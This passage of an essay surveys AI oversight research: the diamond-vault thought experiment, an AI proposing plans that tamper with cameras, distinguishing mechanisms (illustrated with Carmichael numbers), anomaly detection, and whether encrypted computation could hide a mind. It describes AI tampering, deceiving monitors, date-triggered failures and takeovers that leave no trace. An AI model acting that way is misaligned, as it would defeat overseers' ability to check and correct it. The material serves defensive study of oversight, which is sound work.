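The informed oversight problem also arises when an overseer judges a prediction instead of a finished piece of work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that uses the current camera footage to predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos for many plans, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest.

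The plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. A plan that keeps thieves out gets a good rating because the video shows the diamond on its pedestal. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake gets the same rating, and so does one that covers the lens with a photograph of the diamond. The search can find plans like these last two without anyone intending it, as with the engineer's fixed set of tests.

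More cameras would help, since a plan would then have to fool all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a way round any set of sensors. They think it would be dangerous to depend on staying ahead of one's own security system.

### What the predictor might know

To predict the video correctly, the predictor apparently has to account for the tampering. If it didn't account for the photograph covering the lens, it would predict an empty pedestal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report facts like this, which shape its predictions without appearing in them. If people could ask "Is the diamond still there?" and get an honest answer, they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

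In 2020 Christiano called the underlying difficulty *inaccessible information*. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and see, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even to someone whose model predicts her words by representing her thoughts. Christiano compared relying on accessible information alone to running a company only by quick experiments on easily measured things. The company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its software decay, because neither would show in the measurements.

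One possible remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. People would train it on simple cases where they know what happened. Two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A *direct translator* expresses the predictor's representation of the vault in human terms, whereas a *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct label. If the trainers sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

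### Two ways to pass a test

Researchers looking for an honest reporter assume that the predictor's calculations contain the answer. Christiano questioned that assumption in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). He asked whether two clearly different mechanisms, or ways a result comes about, could produce the same good-looking result with no efficient procedure (a *discriminator*) for telling which one had produced it.

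His best example comes from testing whether numbers are prime. Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640 that if $n$ is prime, then for any whole number $a$, $a^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $n$. The Fermat test picks a random $a$ below $n$ and checks this. It is fast even when $n$ has hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring quickly reaches very high powers. Most composite numbers soon fail. For example, $2^{15}$ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15, not 2, so 15 is not prime.

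But 561 passes for every $a$, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's theorem, $a^2$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, $a^{10}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 11, and $a^{16}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 17, as long as $a$ is not a multiple of the divisor. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 in all three cases, so $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If $a$ is a multiple of one of the factors, both remainders for that factor are 0. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide $a^{561} - a$, and therefore 561 does too.

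Composite numbers that pass for every $a$ are *Carmichael numbers*, and 561 is the smallest. Primes pass because they have no prime factor except themselves, but Carmichael numbers pass because of a series of coincidences among their factors. There are only 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone testing random numbers would hardly ever find one.

This changes when someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has some other property. Suppose that, below a million, one in ten Carmichael numbers has the property but only one in 100,000 primes does. On average, a search of that range will find about four Carmichael numbers and less than one prime.

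For numbers, a good discriminator exists. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that if $n$ is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and $n - 1$, which behaves like −1. When $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1, the test halves the exponent and looks again, and it continues for as long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even. With $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, the remainders are as follows:

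- $2^{560}$ leaves 1
- $2^{280}$ leaves 1
- $2^{140}$ leaves 67

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 that is neither 1 nor −1, which makes it a witness that 561 is composite. It also yields factors, since 66 shares the factor 33 with 561 and 68 shares the factor 17. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices of $a$ show that it is composite, so the chance that 20 random choices all fail is less than one in a trillion.

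The parts of the example correspond to parts of the vault problem:

| Testing numbers | Guarding the diamond |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predicted video shows the diamond in place |
| It passes because it is prime | The diamond really is there |
| It passes because it is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the cameras |
| Searching for a passing number with a further property finds mostly Carmichael numbers | Searching for a workable plan with a good video finds mostly tampering |
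| The Miller–Rabin test separates the two kinds | A discriminator would do so, if one exists |

Mathematicians had Fermat's theorem for more than three centuries before they found an efficient test without this weakness in the 1970s. AI developers might similarly have a predictor that has learned the equivalent of the Fermat test and no way to find the equivalent of Miller–Rabin. Christiano sees no obvious mechanical way to turn the weaker test into the stronger one. The stronger test is also more complicated, so a training process might learn the weaker one much sooner.

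### A 20% chance

Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of "it is always possible to tell different mechanisms apart" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. In its favour, he knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms without a known discriminator. It would also be odd for a structure inside a calculation to affect the result yet leave no detectable trace.

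He gave the lack of counterexamples little weight. The claim covers every possible computation, and "clearly different mechanisms" has no exact definition, so it is hard to say what a counterexample would look like.

Calculations can also depend on a structure without displaying it. Suppose 100 workers can each do some of 100 jobs. Draw a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and write a random number wherever the worker can do the job and a zero everywhere else. The determinant, a standard calculation on the grid, is almost certainly not zero if every worker can be given a different job they can do, and is always zero otherwise. A nonzero determinant therefore shows that a suitable assignment exists without identifying it.

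### If nothing can tell them apart

If tampering has no discriminator, several methods of overseeing AI fail, including the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that even perfect labels for every training case would not help, because there would be no discriminator for training to find.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has the same problem. Someone can understand every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether a number that passes it is prime.

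Debate between two AI systems does not help either if the best plans come from a predictor of this kind, because neither debater can find the difference to show the judge. Christiano notes that the resulting system may then perform poorly rather than tamper. But doing without plans that nobody understands would be a competitive disadvantage, which could itself be catastrophic if it were large enough. Still, he expects that existing methods could work for a long time, possibly even with systems well beyond human ability.

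### Whether the AI knows

Christiano agrees that if the predictor's calculations do not distinguish the two cases, the AI could reasonably count as not knowing that it is tampering. One could then argue that the AI is not hiding anything and that the failure is not one of *alignment*, which means getting an AI to do what people intend. But Christiano does not want to dismiss the danger because of a word as vague as "knowledge", since the AI would still be choosing effective plans that take control away from people.

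A reader of Christiano's post argued that the problem is a lack of capability. An AI whose training examples include no Carmichael numbers cannot learn to recognise them, just as it cannot learn about tampering by a physical force that nobody has discovered. Once people have caught a case, they can train the AI on it. Christiano answered that he is worried about an AI that correctly predicts that a tampered video will look good, using the same calculations as for honest plans, and keeps trying plans until one passes. A force the AI cannot predict does not worry him, because the AI would not choose a plan because of an effect it could not foresee. Training on caught cases also requires people to recognise tampering when it happens, and whether they can is in doubt.

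Another reader distinguished having a discriminator from having a way to find one. The Miller–Rabin test shows that a discriminator exists for primes, but mathematicians found it by studying numbers, not by using a general method that takes any test and produces a better one. An overseer of many different AI models would need such a method. Christiano replied that no such method could work on every program, because a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can recover its structure. But whatever process found the scrambled program could have found the unscrambled one as easily. He therefore hopes for a method that may use a hint about the model, as long as the hint is no harder to learn than the model.

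### Managing without a discriminator

Christiano also describes three fallbacks. The simplest is to make tampering harder than doing the task. If faking the footage from a hundred cameras takes more work than guarding the diamond, a search is likely to find an honest plan first. Other AI systems could help design the sensors. Overseers could also search the records for anything suspicious and reject a plan on slight evidence, since they would not have to prove tampering.

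One reader suggested hiding a tag with a secret cryptographic key inside the diamond. A laser would keep sending new questions to the tag, which would flash back answers that require the key. To fake the video, a thief would have to extract the key or reroute the signals in the time between two frames. This would work well for a diamond, but most things people care about cannot carry a tag.

Christiano has two doubts about relying on sensors. If a "sensor reading" is whatever finally arrives in a data centre, an AI that seized the data centre could rewrite every reading. He is also frightened by the idea of a world in which the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could, and only strong defences stop them.

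A less demanding goal is to make the sensors good enough that nobody defeats them by accident. Random plans would then almost never involve tampering, so a plan that did would have to come from some part of the AI that aims at tampering. Examining that part might show whether a plan involves tampering, even if examining the predictor does not. But if the predictor can predict success without distinguishing the mechanisms, the part that proposes plans may be able to propose successful ones without distinguishing them either.

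The remaining fallback is to assume that the AI understands what is going on, and to check that assumption. Researchers would define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, design methods that catch any tampering it knows about, and monitor whether its understanding is good enough. Being prime is a fact about a number with little internal structure. But a model that really understands a vault has to represent light, cameras and people, and it may be unable to treat a diamond and a photograph of one as the same thing.

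### The normal reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the main approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. ARC would collect many cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's calculations, of why the cameras show it. For each new plan, a program would check whether the same explanation still applied. Normally, the image is steady because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect replica between two frames, the image is just as steady, but only because the thief copied the original. The program could raise an alarm even if nobody had seen a swap before.

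David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that such a program could distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. In his *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, thieves attack with a swarm of nanobots, the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe for a reason that didn't appear in the examples, so the alarm goes off. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill would trigger it, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger cases. He admits that the disagreement is hard to settle without a working algorithm.

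ARC's answer was that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If someone deletes half the steps of an honest plan, a thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will agree that it has gone. If someone deletes half the steps of a plan to doctor two cameras, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems:

- A plan with 300 steps has $2^{300}$ subsets of steps, as in the test for harm, although an efficient search might not need to try them all.
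- If the AI hires people to do the tampering, deleting the step in which it hires them removes all the tampering at once, so the cameras still agree.
- If a thief is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest AI's defences leaves some cameras doctored and others not, so the honest AI looks guilty.

He reports that ARC had no solution to the last of these. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has yet turned anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on the more basic question of why trained networks perform well at all.

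### Coincidences that need a reason

That work depends on the belief that such an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be threes instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network's performance is a coincidence of this kind, because a network with random weights would almost never do so well.

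In 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns *reversible circuits*, logic circuits whose output always determines their input. Each circuit turns one string of $3n$ bits into another. The outrageous coincidence would be a circuit for which no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

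When $n = 10$, about a million ($2^{20}$) of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The chance that none does is roughly $e^{-1024}$, less than one in $10^{444}$. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones.

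The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that a single efficient procedure, the verifier, can recognise every such reason. The verifier must accept every circuit with the property when given a suitable hint of at most polynomial length, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint.

The 99% figure matters because, if the verifier could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Allowing mistakes makes the conjecture much more plausible, but it also makes the hint weaker than a proof. Among circuits that leave the first $n$ bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other $2n$, about 37% have the property. The verifier has to accept all of those, and since they may have nothing else in common, it will probably accept many of the other 63% too. A hint can therefore explain why a property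 is unsurprising without showing that it holds. The waterworks engineer would need more than that to rule out every dangerous setting.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Neyman suspects that even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it. He has also mentioned experiments in which small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. That is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks have explanations and change direction.

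### Estimating without sampling

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network itself, and only a program would read it. Since 2025 the centre has judged its methods by whether they work at least as well as running the network on random inputs to estimate how often it does something.

Random testing is impractical for very rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an AI causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The overall probability is $10^{-18}$, so random tests would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one case. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. Rare failures matter because they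 can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

The centre wants its estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they never assume untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes inputs of 100 bits, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred random tests all give 1. Extrapolating from the tests would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred cases it has examined, so it gives $100/2^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-29}$, until someone supplies a reason why the output is always 1. This method makes more sense for a network than for something like rainfall, where it would be unreasonable. Training has adjusted the network's weights so that its outputs look good to people, and may have adjusted them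 to fool people, whereas nothing has adjusted the weather in that way.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the claim that a mechanistic estimator can do as well as sampling in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. The estimator is tested on randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer. A stronger version adds that a program monitoring the training could find the explanation in about the time the training takes.

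The best result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights. Their method calculates how each layer changes the average and spread of the inputs, along with more detailed statistics about how the signals vary together, without running any input through the network. They proved that for wide networks of fixed depth, the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, but the method also worked on standard ones with four hidden layers of 256 units. It beat sampling there across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

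In June 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on these methods (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth of the test networks from 8 layers to 32 and the total prize money to more than $150,000. But these networks are random and have no learned mechanisms to confuse, so success on them does not yet show that the approach can detect tampering.

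### Christiano's two bets

For trained networks, Matolcsi (2025) worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pattern as a bare fact. But if it may accept bare facts, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when people ask it to", which would defeat the purpose. Requiring deeper explanations of everything would not work either, because a program might use its whole budget deriving the law of gravity from the model's separate beliefs about falling apples and the Moon, and never look for deception.

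Christiano replied to the critique in 2026 that ARC now accepts facts without an explanation only if they are about data from the outside world. Anything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. The method would favour simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model it refers to. This rule is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but ARC has not yet tested it on a real model. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

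By then Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the centre's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. In the discussion below the post, he acknowledged that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

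A reader asked what such an explanation would reveal about an AI with bad intentions. Christiano answered that it would never describe the AI as "trying" to take over. But people could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate would rise sharply once a takeover attempt began. If the AI took over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing, however, the estimate would be low and would correctly predict what investigators would see. To catch this case, people would have to ask about the causes of their observations instead of the observations themselves, which Christiano says still needs philosophical work.

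Somebody may also have hidden a network's mechanisms on purpose. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that it still works but its code reveals almost nothing about how. If a network's weights could be scrambled the same way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms, before anything can conceal it.

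## Minds running under encryption

A hidden mechanism inside a network matters because of what the network may do, but a hidden mind would matter for its own sake, even if it never affected anyone else. *Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE), an existing cryptographic method, might hide such a mind. It lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The results are also encrypted, so only someone with the key can read them.

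### Computing on hidden numbers

Suppose Ada wants to use Ben's computer without letting him see her data, which consist of ones and zeros. She picks a secret odd number as her key, say 1,001. To hide a bit, she takes a random multiple of the key, adds a small even number and then adds the bit:

- 1 becomes 37 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 37,044
- 0 becomes 52 × 1,001 + 4 + 0 = 52,056

To get a bit back, Ada divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder. The first number leaves 7, which is odd, so the bit was 1. The second leaves 4, which is even, so the bit was 0.

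Ben has only the two long numbers. If he adds them, he gets 89,100. Ada divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 11, which is odd and so stands for 1, the sum of 1 and 0. If Ben multiplies them, he gets 1,928,362,464, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even and so stands for 0, the product of 1 and 0. Ben has done both calculations without learning which bits he added or multiplied. Adding and multiplying bits, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, is enough to build every logic gate, so he could run any program this way.

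The small even numbers protect the key. Without them, Ben might receive 37,037 and 52,052, and he could find the key, 1,001, by computing their greatest common divisor. But the small even numbers also leave remainders that grow under multiplication, and once a remainder exceeds the key, Ada may read the wrong bit. Craig Gentry found a way round this in 2009. From time to time, Ben's computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of Ada's key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder.

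In *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, Aaronson (2009) wrote that Gentry's scheme might turn out to be the biggest cryptographic breakthrough in decades. By an earlier theorem, a quantum computer could break any such scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. Gentry's scheme avoids this by making random choices, as Ada does when she picks her multiples.

Cryptographers call a scheme of this kind secure if no efficient procedure can tell the encryptions of two messages apart noticeably better than by guessing. Ada's key is far too short to meet this standard, but real schemes use much larger numbers.

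### A key in another galaxy

*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk by Aaronson, describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone encrypts a simulation of your brain, sets it running and hides the only key in another galaxy. Everyone in this galaxy sees a computer turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. The question is whether the computer is producing your consciousness.

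Suppose one computer runs an encrypted simulation of a person enjoying a holiday, and another runs one of a person in agony. If the encryption is secure, then by definition an inspector without the key could not tell which was which noticeably better than by guessing at random.

Aaronson explored the view that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records, in which case neither simulation need be conscious. An ordinary computer has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", which means that someone can copy its bits and predict from them what it will do, regardless of the fluctuations underneath. Nobody knows whether a brain has such a layer. Aaronson recommends the view mainly because it would resolve so many puzzles at once, and he does not claim to know that it is correct.

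It also creates at least one problem. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* imagines a quantum simulation of a woman called Alice, whose waste heat collects in a simulated room. Later, a random event determines whether the heat escapes into space for good or the whole simulation runs backwards to its starting state. The physical events up to that moment are the same in both cases, so it would be strange if what happened next determined whether Alice had been conscious.

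### Moving the key, then destroying it

jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that the mind in the thought experiment probably is conscious. (This is the online name of Jessica Taylor, who also wrote the general account of informed oversight.) She is mainly concerned with beliefs, such as the belief that there is a wall behind me, and less with what experiences feel like. The core of her argument goes as follows:

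1. A digital computer can be conscious, for example when it runs a simulation of a brain.
2. Some form of FHE is secure against every computer that physics allows.
3. Encrypting the simulation leaves it conscious if the key is close by.
4. Moving the key further away makes no difference.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.
6. So there can be a conscious mind whose beliefs nobody could efficiently work out, even from the complete physical state of the universe.

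She supports the first claim with an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a brain is replaced piece by piece with a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation were not conscious, the person's experience would have to fade or vanish during the replacement, while they went on behaving as though nothing had happened.

For the third, she imagines a company that employs simulated people and encrypts them so that it can get their work without anyone experiencing it. The company then decrypts the results, which might include papers about consciousness. She finds it hard to believe that nobody was conscious while writing them. She sees encryption as just another layer of software when the key is available.

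If consciousness depended on the key's distance from the computer, it would either stop at some exact distance or fade gradually as the key moved away, with no effect on what the computer did. Destroying a key one light-year away can't affect the computer for at least a year. If somebody later guessed the key, would consciousness have stopped when the key was destroyed and started again with the guess?

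Another reader in the 2014 discussion makes the same point with a story about an office where staff wear the keys to their simulations. Bob gets water on his key and can no longer read his simulation, Alice. Charlie, a simulation with the same architecture, has just given a convincing proof that he is conscious, so Bob concludes that Alice is still conscious but can no longer prove it.

The third claim matters more than the two about the key. Correct results are not enough to show that someone was conscious, because a gigantic lookup table would give the same results, and many people who accept that a simulation could be conscious would not accept that a table could be. But an encrypted simulation also has a counterpart for each addition and multiplication in the original, in the same order. Someone who accepts the first claim because of what a simulation does step by step therefore has little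 reason to reject the third, though anyone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious will already have rejected the first.

Destroying the key does not remove every trace of it. Gentry's method requires the computer to keep an encrypted copy of the key to refresh its data, and that copy survives. Someone who could see the whole history of the universe would also find the original key in the past. jessicata answers that a present experience should not depend on the distant past. In principle, the encrypted data could even have arisen by chance, without anyone choosing a key.

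### Does the mind exceed physics?

Let $h$ be the function that takes the complete physical state of the universe and gives the mental states of everyone in it. jessicata assumes that $h$ exists, meaning that two universes with the same physical state never differ in their minds. If her argument is right, though, no efficient procedure computes $h$. She then asks about a second function, $g$, which starts from the complete state of *reality*. This might include more than physics, such as a computer outside our universe that is simulating it. There are three possibilities:

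- **Mind exceeds reality.** No efficient procedure computes $g$ either. An encrypted person's experiences would then be like mathematical facts that are very hard to work out.
- **Reality has more computing power than physics.** Conway's Game of Life is a simple world made of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If creatures in it protected their messages with RSA, we could simulate their world and read the messages with a large quantum computer, although nobody inside could build one. Whatever underlies our own universe might be more powerful than our computers in the same way.
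- **Reality contains more information than physics.** Facts about minds, or about other large-scale patterns, might be part of reality in their own right, so that nothing would have to compute them from the particles.

She finds the first possibility the least intuitive and leans towards the other two, both of which make strict physicalism false, but she admits she does not know what to think.

J Bostock, replying to jessicata's post, found the first possibility the most intuitive, seeing no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make it possible to compute the brain's contents efficiently. This seems the better view. A product of two large primes completely determines its factors, and nobody concludes from the difficulty of factoring that the factors are something beyond the number. jessicata would reply that an experience is actually happening, whereas hard mathematical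 facts are only there to be worked out, so producing the experience seems to need extra computation. But the encrypted computation is actually happening too. An observer could watch every step of it and would lack only a fast way to translate the steps, which the mind does not need in order to think.

The same point explains how an encrypted person could know something that outsiders can't verify. If she has a headache, she can know it without breaking the encryption, because her reasoning works with the hidden data, while outsiders have to start from the encrypted version. This is consistent with the idea that a person is an efficient procedure, since she and the outsiders have different inputs. She might even know the key, if someone had included it in her memories, but she could not work it out any faster than they could.

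Someone who feels sure that the physical state of the world must efficiently determine which minds exist can also run the argument backwards, treating the sixth claim as absurd and rejecting the first, and so conclude that no computer simulation is ever conscious. But a computer can add up an encrypted payroll even though no efficient procedure can tell from the outside whether the total is odd or even. Anyone defending the backwards argument would have to explain why facts about minds must be readable from outside when facts about payrolls need not be. The obvious difference is that a payroll total is useful only to someone who reads it, while pain is bad for whoever feels it, which makes outside readability seem less important for pain.

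### Rocks, keys and interpretations

If a mind can exist in data that look random, perhaps minds exist everywhere, since a sufficiently contrived dictionary could translate the jostling of atoms in a rock into any train of thought. Adele Lopez, another commenter on jessicata's post, suggests taking into account the complexity of the interpretation, measured by the length of the shortest program that carries it out. This rules out the rock, because its dictionary would have to contain the whole train of thought, and the thinking would then be in the dictionary. An encrypted simulation needs only a decryption program and a key, which are tiny compared with a simulated brain.

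One participant in the 2014 discussion went further and proposed that an encrypted mind counts for exponentially less as its key gets longer. With a 256-bit key, it would count about $10^{77}$ times less than the same mind without encryption. This is hard to accept ethically, since a torturer could make any amount of suffering negligible by choosing a longer key. The discount also may not follow from the complexity of the interpretation, because a short program can try every key and keep the one whose output makes sense. Such a program would take impractically long to run, but its code hardly gets longer as the key does.

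That reply works only if the right key can be recognised, and usually it could be. There are $2^{256}$ keys of 256 bits, but a record of a million bits could have $2^{1000000}$ different contents, nearly all of them noise, so a wrong key is extremely unlikely to produce the record of a second person's life. But if the key is as long as the data and every key is allowed, every possible record is a decryption under some key, and the encrypted data gives no reason to pick one mind over another. Another participant in the 2014 discussion argued that FHE avoids this because the computer needs at least some public information about the key to run. Otherwise, one run on $N$ bits of data would amount to $2^N$ different simulations at once.

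Bostock suggested that an observer who can find the right high-level description of an ordinary brain might also find it for an encrypted one, because encryption only rearranges a computation in a reversible way. jessicata replied that if the scheme is secure, the difficulty lies in finding that description. The description exists, but a fast method of finding it would also break the encryption.

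### Is anyone there, and how are they?

FHE hides the data but not necessarily the program. Ben knows which additions and multiplications he is carrying out. If an inspector accepts that simulations can be conscious and sees a computer running a known brain simulator on encrypted data, they have good reason to think a mind is present. But they can't learn whether that mind is content or in agony.

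A more careful owner can encrypt the program as well and have the computer run a general-purpose interpreter on it. The visible operations are the same whether the hidden program simulates a person or forecasts the weather, so the inspector can no longer tell whether the computer is running a mind at all. The inspector can still use the amount of computing to set an upper limit on the number of brains being simulated, because each one requires some minimum amount.

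Not knowing whether an encrypted computation contains a mind calls for a different response than not knowing how that mind is faring. If a mind is probably present, it is reasonable to require evidence about its welfare before allowing the computation to continue. If the computation could be anything, it is more likely to be processing a bank's accounts or a hospital's records, and a ban on all unreadable computations would mostly affect uses like these. Decryption also helps less in determining whether a mind is present, because people could read the program and still disagree about whether a program of that sort is conscious.

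### What the encryption rests on

Nobody has proved that any FHE scheme is secure. Most rely on the difficulty of a problem called *learning with errors* (LWE), which is to find a list of secret numbers from many equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. If the answers were exact, school algebra would be enough. The small errors serve the same purpose as Ada's even numbers, and no efficient method for solving LWE is known, even for a quantum computer. LWE is one of a family of *lattice problems*, which concern regular grids of points in very many dimensions.

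Plain LWE needs large tables of random coefficients, which makes it slow. Variants called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE build the tables from repeating patterns. This makes them much faster but adds structure that an attacker could try to exploit.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the algorithm solves some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. One such running time, $n^{\log n}$, eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than $2^n$. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* adds that Anthropic published a Lean formalisation of the main claims.

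The attack has no practical use at present. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed it, called its cost "galactic". Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption and signature standards built on structured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Plain LWE is unaffected. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says that three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

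FHE is more exposed than the two standards. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the result affects efficient schemes such as BFV and CKKS but not GSW, a very slow scheme based on plain LWE. The attack becomes more effective as the repeating blocks get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA add more blocks of the same size for extra security, while BFV and CKKS generally use larger blocks for larger computations. Someone who wanted to hide a mind from future quantum computers would do better to choose plain LWE and accept that the mind would run much more slowly.

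Technically, jessicata's second claim still holds even for the structured schemes, because quasi-polynomial time is more than polynomial time. That may change, since the review group expects improvements to the attack soon. IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis.

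A potentially larger threat emerged in August 2026, when Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem to which researchers had reduced important lattice problems. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that seems to rule out his approach. Simon revised his paper in October, but the three researchers have not withdrawn their result.

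On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details, but they say the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, so there is no sign that lattice-based FHE is affected.

### Approving a plan that contains ciphertext

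Suppose an AI system proposes a network of data centres that would run a large encrypted computation for several years. The overseer can inspect the buildings, the power supply and every operation the computers will perform. If the computation contains suffering, these inspections will not reveal it, however long they continue. In Armstrong's siren worlds, by contrast, the bad features have to be somewhere inspectors would not look.

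Whoever sets up the computation can still read the data at that point, so an overseer can use the computation's provenance to settle questions that can't be settled by inspecting the encrypted version. The maker can hand over the original program, its starting data, the key and the random numbers used to encrypt them. The overseer then repeats the encryption and checks that the result matches, bit for bit, what the data centres are about to run.

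An honest maker can therefore prove innocence, unlike an honest agent in the hash example. The check can still fail. The decrypted program might itself be running another encrypted program, whose key the overseer would also have to ask for. An honest maker may also have a good reason to refuse to share the key, if the data are other people's medical records.

The best time to ask whether an encrypted computation contains a mind is before it starts. If the overseer discovers the computation after the key and records are gone, switching it off might end either a torment or a happy life. Pausing it and storing a copy of the encrypted data is safer, because the copy preserves the mind's state, if there is one, while people look for the key. If somebody breaks the encryption decades later, they could read the copy and might learn of suffering that ended before anyone could have known about it.

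## Certifying a program that a plan relies on

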